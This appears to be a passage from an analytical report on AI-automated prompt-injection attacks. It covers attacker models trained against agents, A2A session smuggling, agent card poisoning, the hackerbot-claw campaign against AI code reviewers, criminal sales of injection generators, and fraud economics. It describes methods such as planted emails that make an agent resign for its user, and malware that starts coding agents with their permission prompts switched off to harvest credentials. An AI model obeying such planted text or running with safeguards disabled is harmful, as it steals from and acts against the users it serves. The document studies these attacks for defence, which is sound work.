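OpenAI has used this kind of loop to attack its own web browser, Atlas, in which a ChatGPT agent can read pages, click and type for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning. Before finalizing a payload, the model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker model uses this record to revise the text and test it again.

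In the published example, the attacker model wrote an email with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, resigned on the user's behalf and never wrote the reply. OpenAI says its attacker can get the agent to carry out harmful sequences of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies missing from the company's human testing and from outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

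OpenAI does not report a success rate or the number of attempts, so the example shows only that the method can find a serious attack. An outsider would also find it harder to mount such an attack, because OpenAI's attacker model receives the agent's full reasoning, which the company does not show to users.

OpenAI presented a later attacker model, GPT-Red, on 15 July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models*, 2026). GPT-Red trains alongside several defending models and earns a reward whenever it makes one of them fail. Sample scenarios include fraudulent payment instructions and switching off two-factor authentication, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 Sol and reports that Sol fails one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. That figure comes from OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark,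 so it doesn't measure resistance to text planted in an email.

### Success rates, queries and transfer

AutoInject's attacker model has 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Chen and colleagues allowed it up to 260 queries for each pair of user task and attacker goal. The table compares AutoInject's success on AgentDojo with that of the best of six fixed templates written by people.

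| Target | Best fixed template | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (banking tasks only) | 5.7% | 12.6% |

A fixed template doesn't change after a failure, whereas AutoInject could make hundreds of revisions, so much of the difference may come from persistence. All four models are also old or small. *AutoDojo* (2026) offers a fairer comparison because every attack was allowed the same number of test runs. It reports that its own program succeeded in 52.4 per cent of cases against an undefended agent, compared with 23.1 per cent for the best of four earlier automated attacks. Against Progent, a defence that restricts the agent's tool calls, the figures were only 7.7 and 5.1 per cent.

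Newer models resist almost everything that an untrained attacker model writes, which leaves the loop with no successes to learn from. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, call this the cold-start problem. Their attacker model writes a group of K payloads for each task and learns by comparing the successes with the failures. If each payload succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group contains at least one success and one failure is

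1 - (1 - s)^K - s^K

About 65 per cent of groups of ten are useful when s is 10 per cent, but only about 1 per cent are useful when s is 0.1 per cent. Attacker models trained directly against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra had no successes in the final test.

Yin and colleagues solved this by training a 4-billion-parameter attacker model against increasingly difficult targets, first GPT-5 nano, then Luna, then Terra. They moved on only when the model could occasionally beat the next target. When they left out Luna, the attacker succeeded against Terra within ten attempts in 1.6 per cent of cases, compared with 45.0 per cent for the full series. Starting with the weaker GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-5 nano reduced success against Luna from 87.5 to 1.4 per cent.

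They then used the finished attacker model on six models it had never practised on.

| Target | Practised on it? | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Yes | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B with SecOPD | No | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | No | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | No | 14.2% | 35.5% |
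| GLM 5.3 Flash | No | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 6.6% | 21.8% |

SecOPD, a training method meant to protect a model against adaptive attacks, did not prevent these. Before it was trained, the same attacker model had almost no success against any of the six.

The overall success rates include GitHub tasks similar to those used to train the attacker model. On shopping tasks, which it was not trained on, its attacks succeeded against Terra within ten attempts in 31.7 per cent of cases, and on AgentDojo in 29.9 per cent. The main results do not cover GPT-5.6 Sol or any Claude model.

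If an attack developed on one model also works on another, a criminal does not need to practise on the victim. The attacker can pay for access to a commercial model, develop a payload there and send it to a company once. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 39.1 per cent for injections that worked on the weaker DeepSeek-R1. Dziemian and colleagues found the same pattern with human attackers, so practising on a strong model is more useful to an attacker.

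An attacker model can also remain effective against a new version of the model it was trained to attack. Yin and colleagues trained theirs further against Muse Spark 1.2, then tested it on version 1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant to injection. The attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 73.9 per cent of cases.

### One agent misleading another

A hostile agent in conversation with another agent can adapt each message to the previous reply, whereas an attacker can't change an email after sending it. In October 2025, Unit 42 demonstrated this with the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard from Google that lets agents from different companies delegate work to one another. Unit 42 calls the method agent session smuggling.

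In the first demonstration, a user asks a financial assistant for news about the AI market. The assistant passes the request to an outside research assistant that the attacker controls. Before answering, the research assistant sends a series of harmless-looking questions. In its replies, the financial assistant gradually reveals its standing instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. The research assistant then delivers the news, which is the only part of the exchange that a user of a normal product would see. In the second demonstration, the research assistant adds its own requirements before it answers, and the financial assistant buys ten shares that the user never requested.

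Unit 42 says it has not observed the method in real attacks. It gives no success rate, and for the share purchase it assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had. It also reports no comparison with a script that sends the same questions every time, so it is unclear how much the attacker's AI contributed. The best defence it proposes is for the software to pause before any sensitive action and have the user confirm it through a channel that neither agent can influence. This would work whether the attacker used an AI or a script.

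An attacker can also mislead an agent over A2A without using AI. Every agent publishes an agent card, a short description of what it can do, and the model that assigns work receives these cards in its context window. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes research in which a malicious agent's card contained instructions that could make the agent receiving it send out sensitive data. *One Agent to Rule Them All*, a conference talk, presents the same weakness. As with a poisoned tool description, the attacker only has to write the card once.

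### hackerbot-claw and the reviewer that refused

Help Net Security has blamed a bot named hackerbot-claw for the LiteLLM compromise, but the best-documented attacks under that name took place between 27 February and 2 March 2026. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper of Datadog, reports that in those four days a GitHub account opened 16 pull requests and two issues and posted eight comments across nine repositories. Datadog was one of the targets and sells monitoring and security products.

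Most of the attacks were conventional. The bot hid shell commands in the names of branches and files, or in scripts that a project's automated jobs would run. Sharma gives three different counts of the targets where this succeeded: at least four, five, and at least six out of seven. The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used scanner for software flaws. The attacker used a stolen access token to make its repository private, delete years of releases and publish a malicious extension.

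Only a few of the attacks targeted an AI system's decision. The open-source project ambient-code used Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to review pull requests. Claude Code takes standing instructions from a project file named CLAUDE.md. On 28 February the bot submitted a pull request that replaced 109 lines of this file with instructions to alter the project's README, save the change and post a comment approving the pull request. The project ran its reviews on the submitted copy of the code, so Claude Code received the bot's instructions instead of the project's own.

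The reviewer did not follow the file's instructions. It posted a warning that the file contained a prompt injection and recommended closing the pull request. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, reports that this took 82 seconds. The bot returned 12 minutes later with a milder version that presented the instructions as normal review policy, and the reviewer refused again. According to Sharma, the log of the second review shows that the model had loaded the false file and identified it as malicious.

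The project had also restricted the reviewer's tools. The reviewer could read pull requests and post comments but not write files, so it couldn't have altered the README. Only the model's refusal, however, prevented it from posting the false approval, which a maintainer might have relied on.

The bot also targeted Datadog, filing two issues aimed at an agent that assigns incoming reports to teams. One contained instructions to put a label on every open issue, and the other to add the bot to the list of people responsible for the code. The issues mentioned specific defences in the agent's standing instructions, so the attacker had evidently studied those instructions. The agent, which also ran on Claude, ignored both attempts.

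Four refusals are encouraging, but too few to establish a low success rate. Even if such messages worked 53 per cent of the time, there would be about a one in 20 chance that all four would fail. These messages were also conspicuous because their demands had nothing to do with reviewing code or sorting reports, whereas the title in the Cline attack contained a more ordinary request.

Datadog also has an AI reviewer that checks pull requests for malicious code. It raised an alarm 33 seconds after the bot opened its first pull request, but an automated job had already run the bot's command at 17 seconds. That command failed, but a second attempt 18 minutes later worked, and the bot added a harmless change on a branch of its own. Hamsen and colleagues credit the limits on the job's permissions, as well as the alarm, with preventing a worse outcome.

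When a developer opened a project, the malicious Trivy extension tried to start five different AI coding agents on the developer's machine with their permission requests switched off, and prompted them to collect passwords and keys. One version of the prompt was about 2,000 words long and presented the theft as a compliance investigation. The Nx malware had used local agents in much the same way. A later version of the Trivy prompt told the agents to upload the results to a new repository in the developer's account, but Cohen found no public repository with the specified name.

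### Evidence that the bot was autonomous

The account's profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5, and Sharma repeats this as fact. But anyone can write such a profile, and the account's owner used this one to ask for cryptocurrency donations, so had a reason to make the bot sound remarkable.

Cohen, of the AI security company Pillar Security, looked for better evidence in the timing of the bot's actions. The bot submitted its first change to one project 11 seconds after copying it. In another project, it confirmed that its code had run and, 11 minutes later, submitted a new version that stole an access token. Other records suggest that a person was involved. Somebody started 10 of the 69 jobs on the bot's profile by hand, in four sessions that would fit one person's working hours. After the theft from Trivy, the profile also published its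 results less often, perhaps to attract less attention.

According to Cohen's summary, the agent highly likely operated autonomously, but according to the detailed assessment, a human operator used a language model to carry out the work. Both accounts can be true if a person chose the targets and methods and the model handled each attack. But the 11-minute interval appears in the summary as a sign of machine speed and in the assessment as a sign of human judgement, so it can't be strong evidence for either.

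The speed shows that the attacks were automated, but not that they used AI, since an ordinary script can submit a prepared change in 11 seconds. The variety of the attacks is somewhat better evidence of AI, because the bot fitted its commands to a different weakness in each project, though a skilled person could have done that too. Nobody has published a log from the attacker's model, and it is unknown whether a model or a person wrote the messages to the AI reviewers. The hackerbot-claw attacks included attempts to manipulate AI decisions, probably by a person who used AI, but the known attempts failed.

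### Phishing code that AI probably wrote

On 18 August 2025, Microsoft (2025) detected phishing emails sent from a small company's hijacked account. The attachment looked like a PDF but was an SVG file, an image format that can contain program code. The code began with an invisible chart of business results as a decoy. The attacker had encoded the working instructions as a long series of words such as "revenue" and "shares", which a script decoded. Opening the file took the user to a fake security check, and Microsoft believes a fake login page would have followed.

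The claim that AI wrote the code comes from Microsoft's AI product, Security Copilot. It listed five signs: long descriptive names with random endings, an overcomplicated structure, generic comments in formal business language, formulaic methods of disguise, and unnecessary technical declarations. Microsoft says only that AI "likely" generated the code. A program for disguising code could produce several of the same features, and nobody has reported an independent check.

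Microsoft's filters, which also use AI, blocked the campaign. They used signals such as emails addressed to their own sender, an image file named like a PDF, and a web domain already linked to phishing. None of these signals depended on whether a person or an AI had written the code. Microsoft describes the campaign as limited, and a vendor can report only the campaigns it noticed.

The case is a weak example of AI attacking AI. The attacker disguised the code to get past security checks, some of which used AI, but Microsoft reports no text addressed to a model. The same disguise could have worked against an older filter or a person glancing at the file.

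### What AI changes for an attacker

AI can cheaply produce a payload that works on a resistant model. One of the AI reviews at ambient-code cost $0.39. If every query to a target cost that much, AutoInject's full budget of 260 queries would cost about $100, little compared with the £18,400 at stake in Marlow's invoice. But a person can write a crude payload for free, and the contestants Dziemian and colleagues studied beat all 13 models by hand. An attacker without the skill to train a model would also have to buy a payload generator.

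AI could help attackers more by varying their payloads. A model can reword a payload for every email, so a filter that searches for known phrases would miss most copies. There is little sign of this on the open web, where Khodayari and colleagues found mostly copied templates, but they searched by phrase and would have missed text that a model had reworded.

How quickly an attacker can adapt depends on the feedback it gets. hackerbot-claw rewrote its message to the reviewer in 12 minutes because the reviewer's refusal was public. A fraudster who writes to Marlow's invoice agent seldom gets such feedback, and 260 strange emails from Harrow would alert somebody. An ad checker's verdicts are more useful feedback for an automated attack, though the platform could notice the repeated submissions and close the account.

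It is hard to tell how often attackers already do this, because investigators can seldom tell from a finished payload what wrote it. In Microsoft's case, the signs of AI authorship came from a long piece of code, but a payload may be only two sentences of ordinary English. Some gradient-based methods produce strings of nonsense that a person would notice, but a language model can write ordinary business prose. To establish that AI wrote a payload, investigators would need an AI company's records, the attacker's own files, or something the attacker carelessly left in the text. The AI assistant's first-person text in the phishing email may be an example of the last.

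The absence of proven cases and the presence of fluent wording are equally weak evidence about whether attackers use AI. Knowing whether they used it in a single attack may make little difference to the defence, because a hold on changed bank details works whether a model or a fraudster wrote the note.

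## Criminal markets, and why attackers have been slow to adopt the method

Criminals who can't build a tool that writes indirect prompt injections may be able to rent one. In July 2026 Proofpoint reported that sellers on closed criminal forums were advertising such tools, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Proofpoint sells a product it promotes as a defence against these injections.

### Four kinds of generator

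The tools write payloads for emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. The email generator hides white-on-white text in an ordinary-looking request for financial data.

The sample PDF is a confidentiality agreement with an instruction to send all spreadsheets to an outside address. The seller placed the instruction deep in the file's raw data, where a program that extracts page text might miss it. Proofpoint calls it debatable whether an agent would process the instruction. VirusTotal's engines found nothing wrong with the file, but that doesn't prove the attack is stealthy, because the file contains no malicious code for them to find.

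In the calendar version, the payload is disguised as a meeting agenda. The test invitation appeared in the recipient's calendar before anyone had accepted it. The sample payload instructs the agent to upload data to the attacker's site and then delete the instructions, so an agent with permission to edit the calendar might remove the main evidence of the attack.

In the web-page version, attackers hide instructions in an advertisement, for instance in an image's text description. An advertising network could then load the text into web pages without the owners' knowledge. Proofpoint says criminals are planning to do this.

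Proofpoint calls all these methods experimental but "explicitly not hypothetical". It has not seen hidden text in email used regularly or on a large scale. Steve Wilson, quoted by the security company ReversingLabs, knows of tools for sale but has seen no evidence that criminals use them routinely in email.

### What an advertisement can establish

An advertisement is good evidence of intent. The seller thought other criminals would pay for injections, and the samples suggest that the seller has at least a working text generator. But an advertisement is weaker evidence than an observed attempt, because it doesn't show that anyone has sent a payload to a victim.

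Sellers' posts give no information about buyers, and praise from other forum members is a poor substitute for it. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes two newcomers who offered access to commercial AI models and quickly attracted endorsements. Sophos, which sells security products and services, has not verified what sellers claim their AI tools can do, and it regards many of the posts as marketing.

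Other criminal AI products give further reason for doubt. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), by Rapid7, another security vendor, describes a market full of short-lived brands, many of them simple interfaces to public models. The creator of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, shut it down in August 2023, yet sellers still use the name for products that share none of its code. Rapid7 thinks some of these services are useful to criminals and others exist mainly to take their money.

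The $150 price is weak evidence that the generator does not work reliably. FraudGPT, which helps with scams against people, started at a few hundred dollars a month in 2023. If a generator reliably made companies' agents hand over files or money, its owner would probably charge more than $150 or keep it private. But a seller may also set a low price to win the first customers.

A buyer's complaint about a generator would be more informative than praise, because the buyer would at least have paid for it and tried it. Criminal forums have arbitration sections where buyers take disputes to the administrators, and investigators could look there for complaints that a generator no longer worked on a particular assistant. They could also look for signs of the same generator, such as identical hidden wording, in emails from unrelated campaigns.

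### AI as a helper and AI as a target

When security companies report on criminals and AI, they mostly describe criminals using it to write phishing emails, translate messages, correct code and sort stolen files. The victims may have no AI at all. The companies report far fewer attacks on an AI system's decisions.

On the forums that Sophos follows, members trade access to models and ask one another for help with basic setup. Since January 2026, recruiters have also advertised for prompt engineers. Many threads are about jailbreaking models that members use themselves. None of the tools that Sophos describes steers a victim's AI agent. Sophos says that only a limited number of criminals currently use generative AI for social engineering, and that some criminals dismiss the technology or worry that it will take their work.

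Rapid7 similarly calls AI a productivity layer for existing crimes. It warns that companies' AI systems are becoming part of what attackers can target, but it mostly means stolen accounts, access keys and the confidential material stored with them, not changes to a model's decisions.

Google's 2026 reports describe a rapid change in how attackers use AI as a helper. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that AI had made attackers more productive at researching victims, deceiving people and developing malware. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), Google's September report described an attacker who broke into a company's cloud systems and set up a group of agents there. The agents scanned for weaknesses, fixed their own errors and switched internet addresses. The attacker planned, built and ran the operation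 in less than six hours and stole thousands of credentials from other organisations.

At the time of the same report, Google had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets. By Google Threat Intelligence Group's November report, it had found a framework that analysed and exploited software flaws without human involvement, in activity aimed at French websites, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. But John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said attackers were mostly exploiting known, unfixed weaknesses faster and at greater scale.

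The evidence on AI as a target has changed less. In the chapter on this subject in its May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers had not achieved a breakthrough against the core security of the leading models and were instead tampering with the software around them, as in the LiteLLM compromise. Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) says that the September report also mentioned attackers targeting coding assistants and security tools based on language models, but the article gives no count of them.

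In one case in the November report, hackers whom Google links to North Korea altered the settings file of Claude Code on victims' machines. When a user started the program, it downloaded a backdoor, which is a hidden means of access. Although the case resembles an attack on an agent, it would have worked whatever the model decided, because the hackers used a feature that runs commands automatically.

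Google is also more likely to discover criminals using AI as a helper than attacking a company's AI system. Its analysts can see how criminals misuse Gemini and what Mandiant, its incident-response business, finds after break-ins. They have no comparable view of instructions hidden in an email to another company's AI assistant. Sophos adds that some criminals may stay off the forums and experiment quietly.

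### New sightings in email

In October 2026 several security companies published warnings about emails aimed at AI assistants. KnowBe4, which sells security training and email protection, published *Are Your AI Assistants the Next Attack Surface?*, about injections that get past an assistant's safeguards and expose the contents of an inbox. Arntz (2026) wrote about the subject in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, published on 12 October by Malwarebytes, which makes antivirus software. Security companies often write about the same cases, so several articles in one month don't prove that there were several campaigns.

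The email vendor Barracuda gave the most detail. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes an email that seemed to come from the recipient's own mailbox and carried a password-protected attachment. The sender put the password in the email's text so the recipient could open the file but an automatic scanner might not be able to. Hidden instructions could make an AI assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary, which would give a recipient who had overlooked it another reason to open it.

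Barracuda also describes an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to include in its summary a false priority task of changing a supplier's payment details. This is close to the attack on Marlow, but here the assistant only has to mislead an employee, who then makes the payment. A company could lose money this way even if its assistant has no access to its bank account.

Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Infosecurity Magazine mentions no victim who paid, so the emails count only as observed attempts. They also show that an attacker can aim one message at both a person and an AI system.

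### Four explanations for the gap

Researchers showed in 2025 that one email could make Copilot leak a company's files, but public evidence of criminals doing the same remains scarce. There are at least four possible reasons. Proofpoint speculates that attacking people may still pay well enough, and Google suggests that attackers may not yet have put the published research to use at scale. Defences and refusals by models may also stop the attempts, or successful attacks may go unrecorded.

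Two searches would help to tell these explanations apart. An email provider could look for hidden instructions in a large sample of old business email, and companies could examine complete logs from a random sample of their agents. The table shows the results to expect if each explanation were the main one.

| Explanation | Payloads in old email | Harm in complete logs | What would increase attacks |
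|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking people still pays | Few | Little | Lower returns from phishing, or more agents worth attacking |
| Research is not yet in use | Few, mostly crude | Little | A reliable tool |
| Defences stop attempts | Many | Little | A way past the defences |
| Successful attacks go unrecorded | Many | Much | Attacks are already common |

Microsoft's 2026 email studies come closest to the first search. Microsoft counted links that open an assistant and messages with invisible characters, so it would have missed the white text offered by the sellers Proofpoint describes.

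**Attacks on people still work.** Microsoft traced 28 per cent of breaches to phishing and social engineering in its 2025 report, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. That supports Proofpoint's view that criminals have little need for a new method. But the figure doesn't measure profit, and Proofpoint's view doesn't fully explain why criminals have been slow to add hidden text to phishing emails, which takes little effort. The explanation would be more convincing if investigators found successful phishing groups that had a working injection tool but didn't use it.

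**Attackers are not yet using the research.** The April web scans fit this explanation. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. One payload in Forcepoint's collection seemed to be a widely distributed test, possibly to find out which AI systems were vulnerable. The generators on the forums would be the next step, since they turn a published technique into a product unskilled criminals can use.

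Technical difficulty alone can't explain the delay. Whoever planted the issue title in Cline's repository copied the idea from Khan's public tests within four weeks. Difficulty also becomes a weaker explanation the longer the research has been public. Criminals' response to a good tool becoming cheap would help distinguish this explanation from Proofpoint's. If attacks increased while phishing remained as profitable as before, criminals had lacked the means, whereas ignoring the tool would show that they had lacked a reason to attack this way.

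**Defences stop attempts.** Models have refused some real attacks, including all four known messages from hackerbot-claw to AI reviewers and agents. Refusals can explain why attempts do little harm, but they explain why researchers find so few serious attempts only if attackers expect to fail and so don't try. Google's statement that nobody has made a breakthrough against the leading models doesn't show that defences are the reason, because it would also be true if few attackers had tried.

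Companies could test this explanation by replaying captured payloads on two copies of an agent, one with its defences and one without. If the payloads worked only on the unprotected copy, that would show that the defences stop them. Nakibly and Babo did something similar with the attacks they found on GitHub, none of which worked after they removed the hidden comments. However, they used substitute agents, so the result doesn't show what happened in the projects the attackers targeted. If the explanation is right, the harm that did occur should also be concentrated among companies with weaker models.

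**Successful attacks go unrecorded.** If Marlow's assistant puts a false task in a summary and an employee carries it out, the payment system records an ordinary action by that employee. *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools* argues that most companies' logs miss the AI's part in such decisions. Actions an agent takes by itself can be just as hard to notice. The Hacker News' *Model Security Is the Wrong Frame* (2026) notes that an AI system reading a thousand records for a routine query looks like normal traffic between programs. According to KnowBe4's *Prompt Injection and the Rise of Agentic Risk*, most organisations don't yet log their agents' behaviour in enough detail to spot unusual actions.

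This explanation is more plausible for leaks and altered rankings than for missing payments. A supplier who hasn't received £18,400 will ask for it, so Marlow will learn that something went wrong, even if it blames the wrong cause. But an assistant can leak a customer list or move a supplier up a ranking without anyone noticing. If unrecorded attacks are common, companies that improve their logging should start to report many more leaks per agent than similar companies that don't. Investigators could also search mailboxes for the original emails, which may still be there long after the attack.

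The scans and the criminals' own habits support the first two explanations more strongly, at least for payment fraud. For data theft, the lack of known cases is weak evidence either way until more companies keep usable logs.

### A cost comparison for an attacker

Suppose a fraudster can send one email to each of 10,000 companies, either to deceive an employee or to inject an agent that can pay bills without approval. The profit is

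profit = N × a × s × V - C

where N is the number of companies, a is the share that have a suitable target, s is the chance of success against each target, V is the average amount stolen, and C is the cost of the campaign. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Invented figures | Phishing people | Injecting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Companies (N) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share with a suitable target (a) | 100% | 2% |
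| Chance of success (s) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Fraudulent payments | 10 | 2 |
| Average payment (V) | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Cost (C) | £2,000 | £3,000 |
| Profit | £48,000 | £7,000 |

In this example, an agent is ten times as easy to deceive as a person, but the fraudster still earns far more from people because so few companies have a suitable agent. A cheaper payload generator wouldn't change the fraudster's choice to target people, because the injection campaign would earn only £10,000 even if it cost nothing.

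If nothing else changed, injection would become a better choice than phishing once more than 10.2 per cent of companies had an agent with the power to make payments. The same would happen if injection's success rate rose from 1 per cent to more than 5.1 per cent, or if the number of payments from phishing fell by more than 82 per cent. Phishing payments might fall that far if companies started to phone suppliers about every change of bank details, but that check would probably also stop payments by agents, so the fraudster might not switch to injection.

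Several of these figures may change together. If the share of companies with a suitable agent grew fivefold to 10 per cent while better models halved the success rate to 0.5 per cent, injection would earn £22,000, and the fraudster would still prefer to target people.

Injection would also be the more profitable method in the original example if each success were worth more than £25,500. This fits the prominence of coding agents in the known incidents, since one stolen publishing token may be worth much more than a false invoice.

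The fraudster could also combine the two attacks by adding the hidden text to the phishing emails. This would bring in both sets of payments, for a profit of £55,000 if the costs simply add up. But a filter might detect the hidden text and block the whole message. With these figures, adding the text stops being worthwhile if it causes filters to block more than about 12 per cent of the emails that would otherwise have got through. Emails that target both people and agents, like the one Barracuda described, could therefore become common well before agents are worth attacking by themselves.

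The comparison covers only mass fraud for money. A spy who wants one company's plans may accept a high cost and a low chance of success, and a state may pay for the attempt. Google also considers the cost of premium models and computing power one of the main barriers to criminal use of AI. That barrier is lower for injection because the victim pays for the model that carries out the attack. The attacker may still need paid access to a similar model for practice.

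### What surveys can measure

Surveys can show how many companies are exposed to such attacks and how prepared they are. Shepherd, an executive at the software company Ivanti, reports in *When AI assistants go rogue* that 42 per cent of office workers use generative AI at work, up 16 percentage points in a year. In the same research, which Ivanti commissioned, 46 per cent said that their employer had not provided some or all of the AI tools they use. Ivanti also found that fewer than two-thirds of British security professionals had formal guardrails for AI systems.

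AI reviewers are spreading too. A report by Mimecast, which sells email security, found that 55 per cent of surveyed organisations used AI to detect and monitor threats, up from 46 per cent a year earlier, according to IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*. Another survey found that 66 per cent of respondents relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. The false task in Barracuda's invoice example works only if an employee trusts the summary in this way.

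None of these percentages is a rate of attack. An office worker who uses a chatbot to improve a letter counts as a user of generative AI, but the chatbot may have no tools and never receive a stranger's email. Surveys about risk measure what respondents think. In *Beware the poisoned prompt*, Collard (2026), who works for KnowBe4's African business, cites a World Economic Forum survey in which 87 per cent of respondents called AI-related vulnerabilities the fastest-growing cyber risk. They may have formed that opinion from the same demonstrations and vendor reports that everyone else sees.

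Asking companies how many injections they have suffered wouldn't solve the problem. A company that keeps poor logs would honestly answer "none". If it improved its logging, it might report 20 the next year, even if the true number had fallen. Respondents may also disagree about what counts, since one may include every attempt by an employee to trick a chatbot and another only thefts by outsiders. If two employees of the same company respond, the same attack could be counted twice.

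A survey could more usefully ask companies whether any of their AI agents can change a supplier's bank details or make a payment without a person's approval. Companies should know this even if they have never detected an attack, and their answers would replace the invented 2 per cent in the cost comparison with a real figure.
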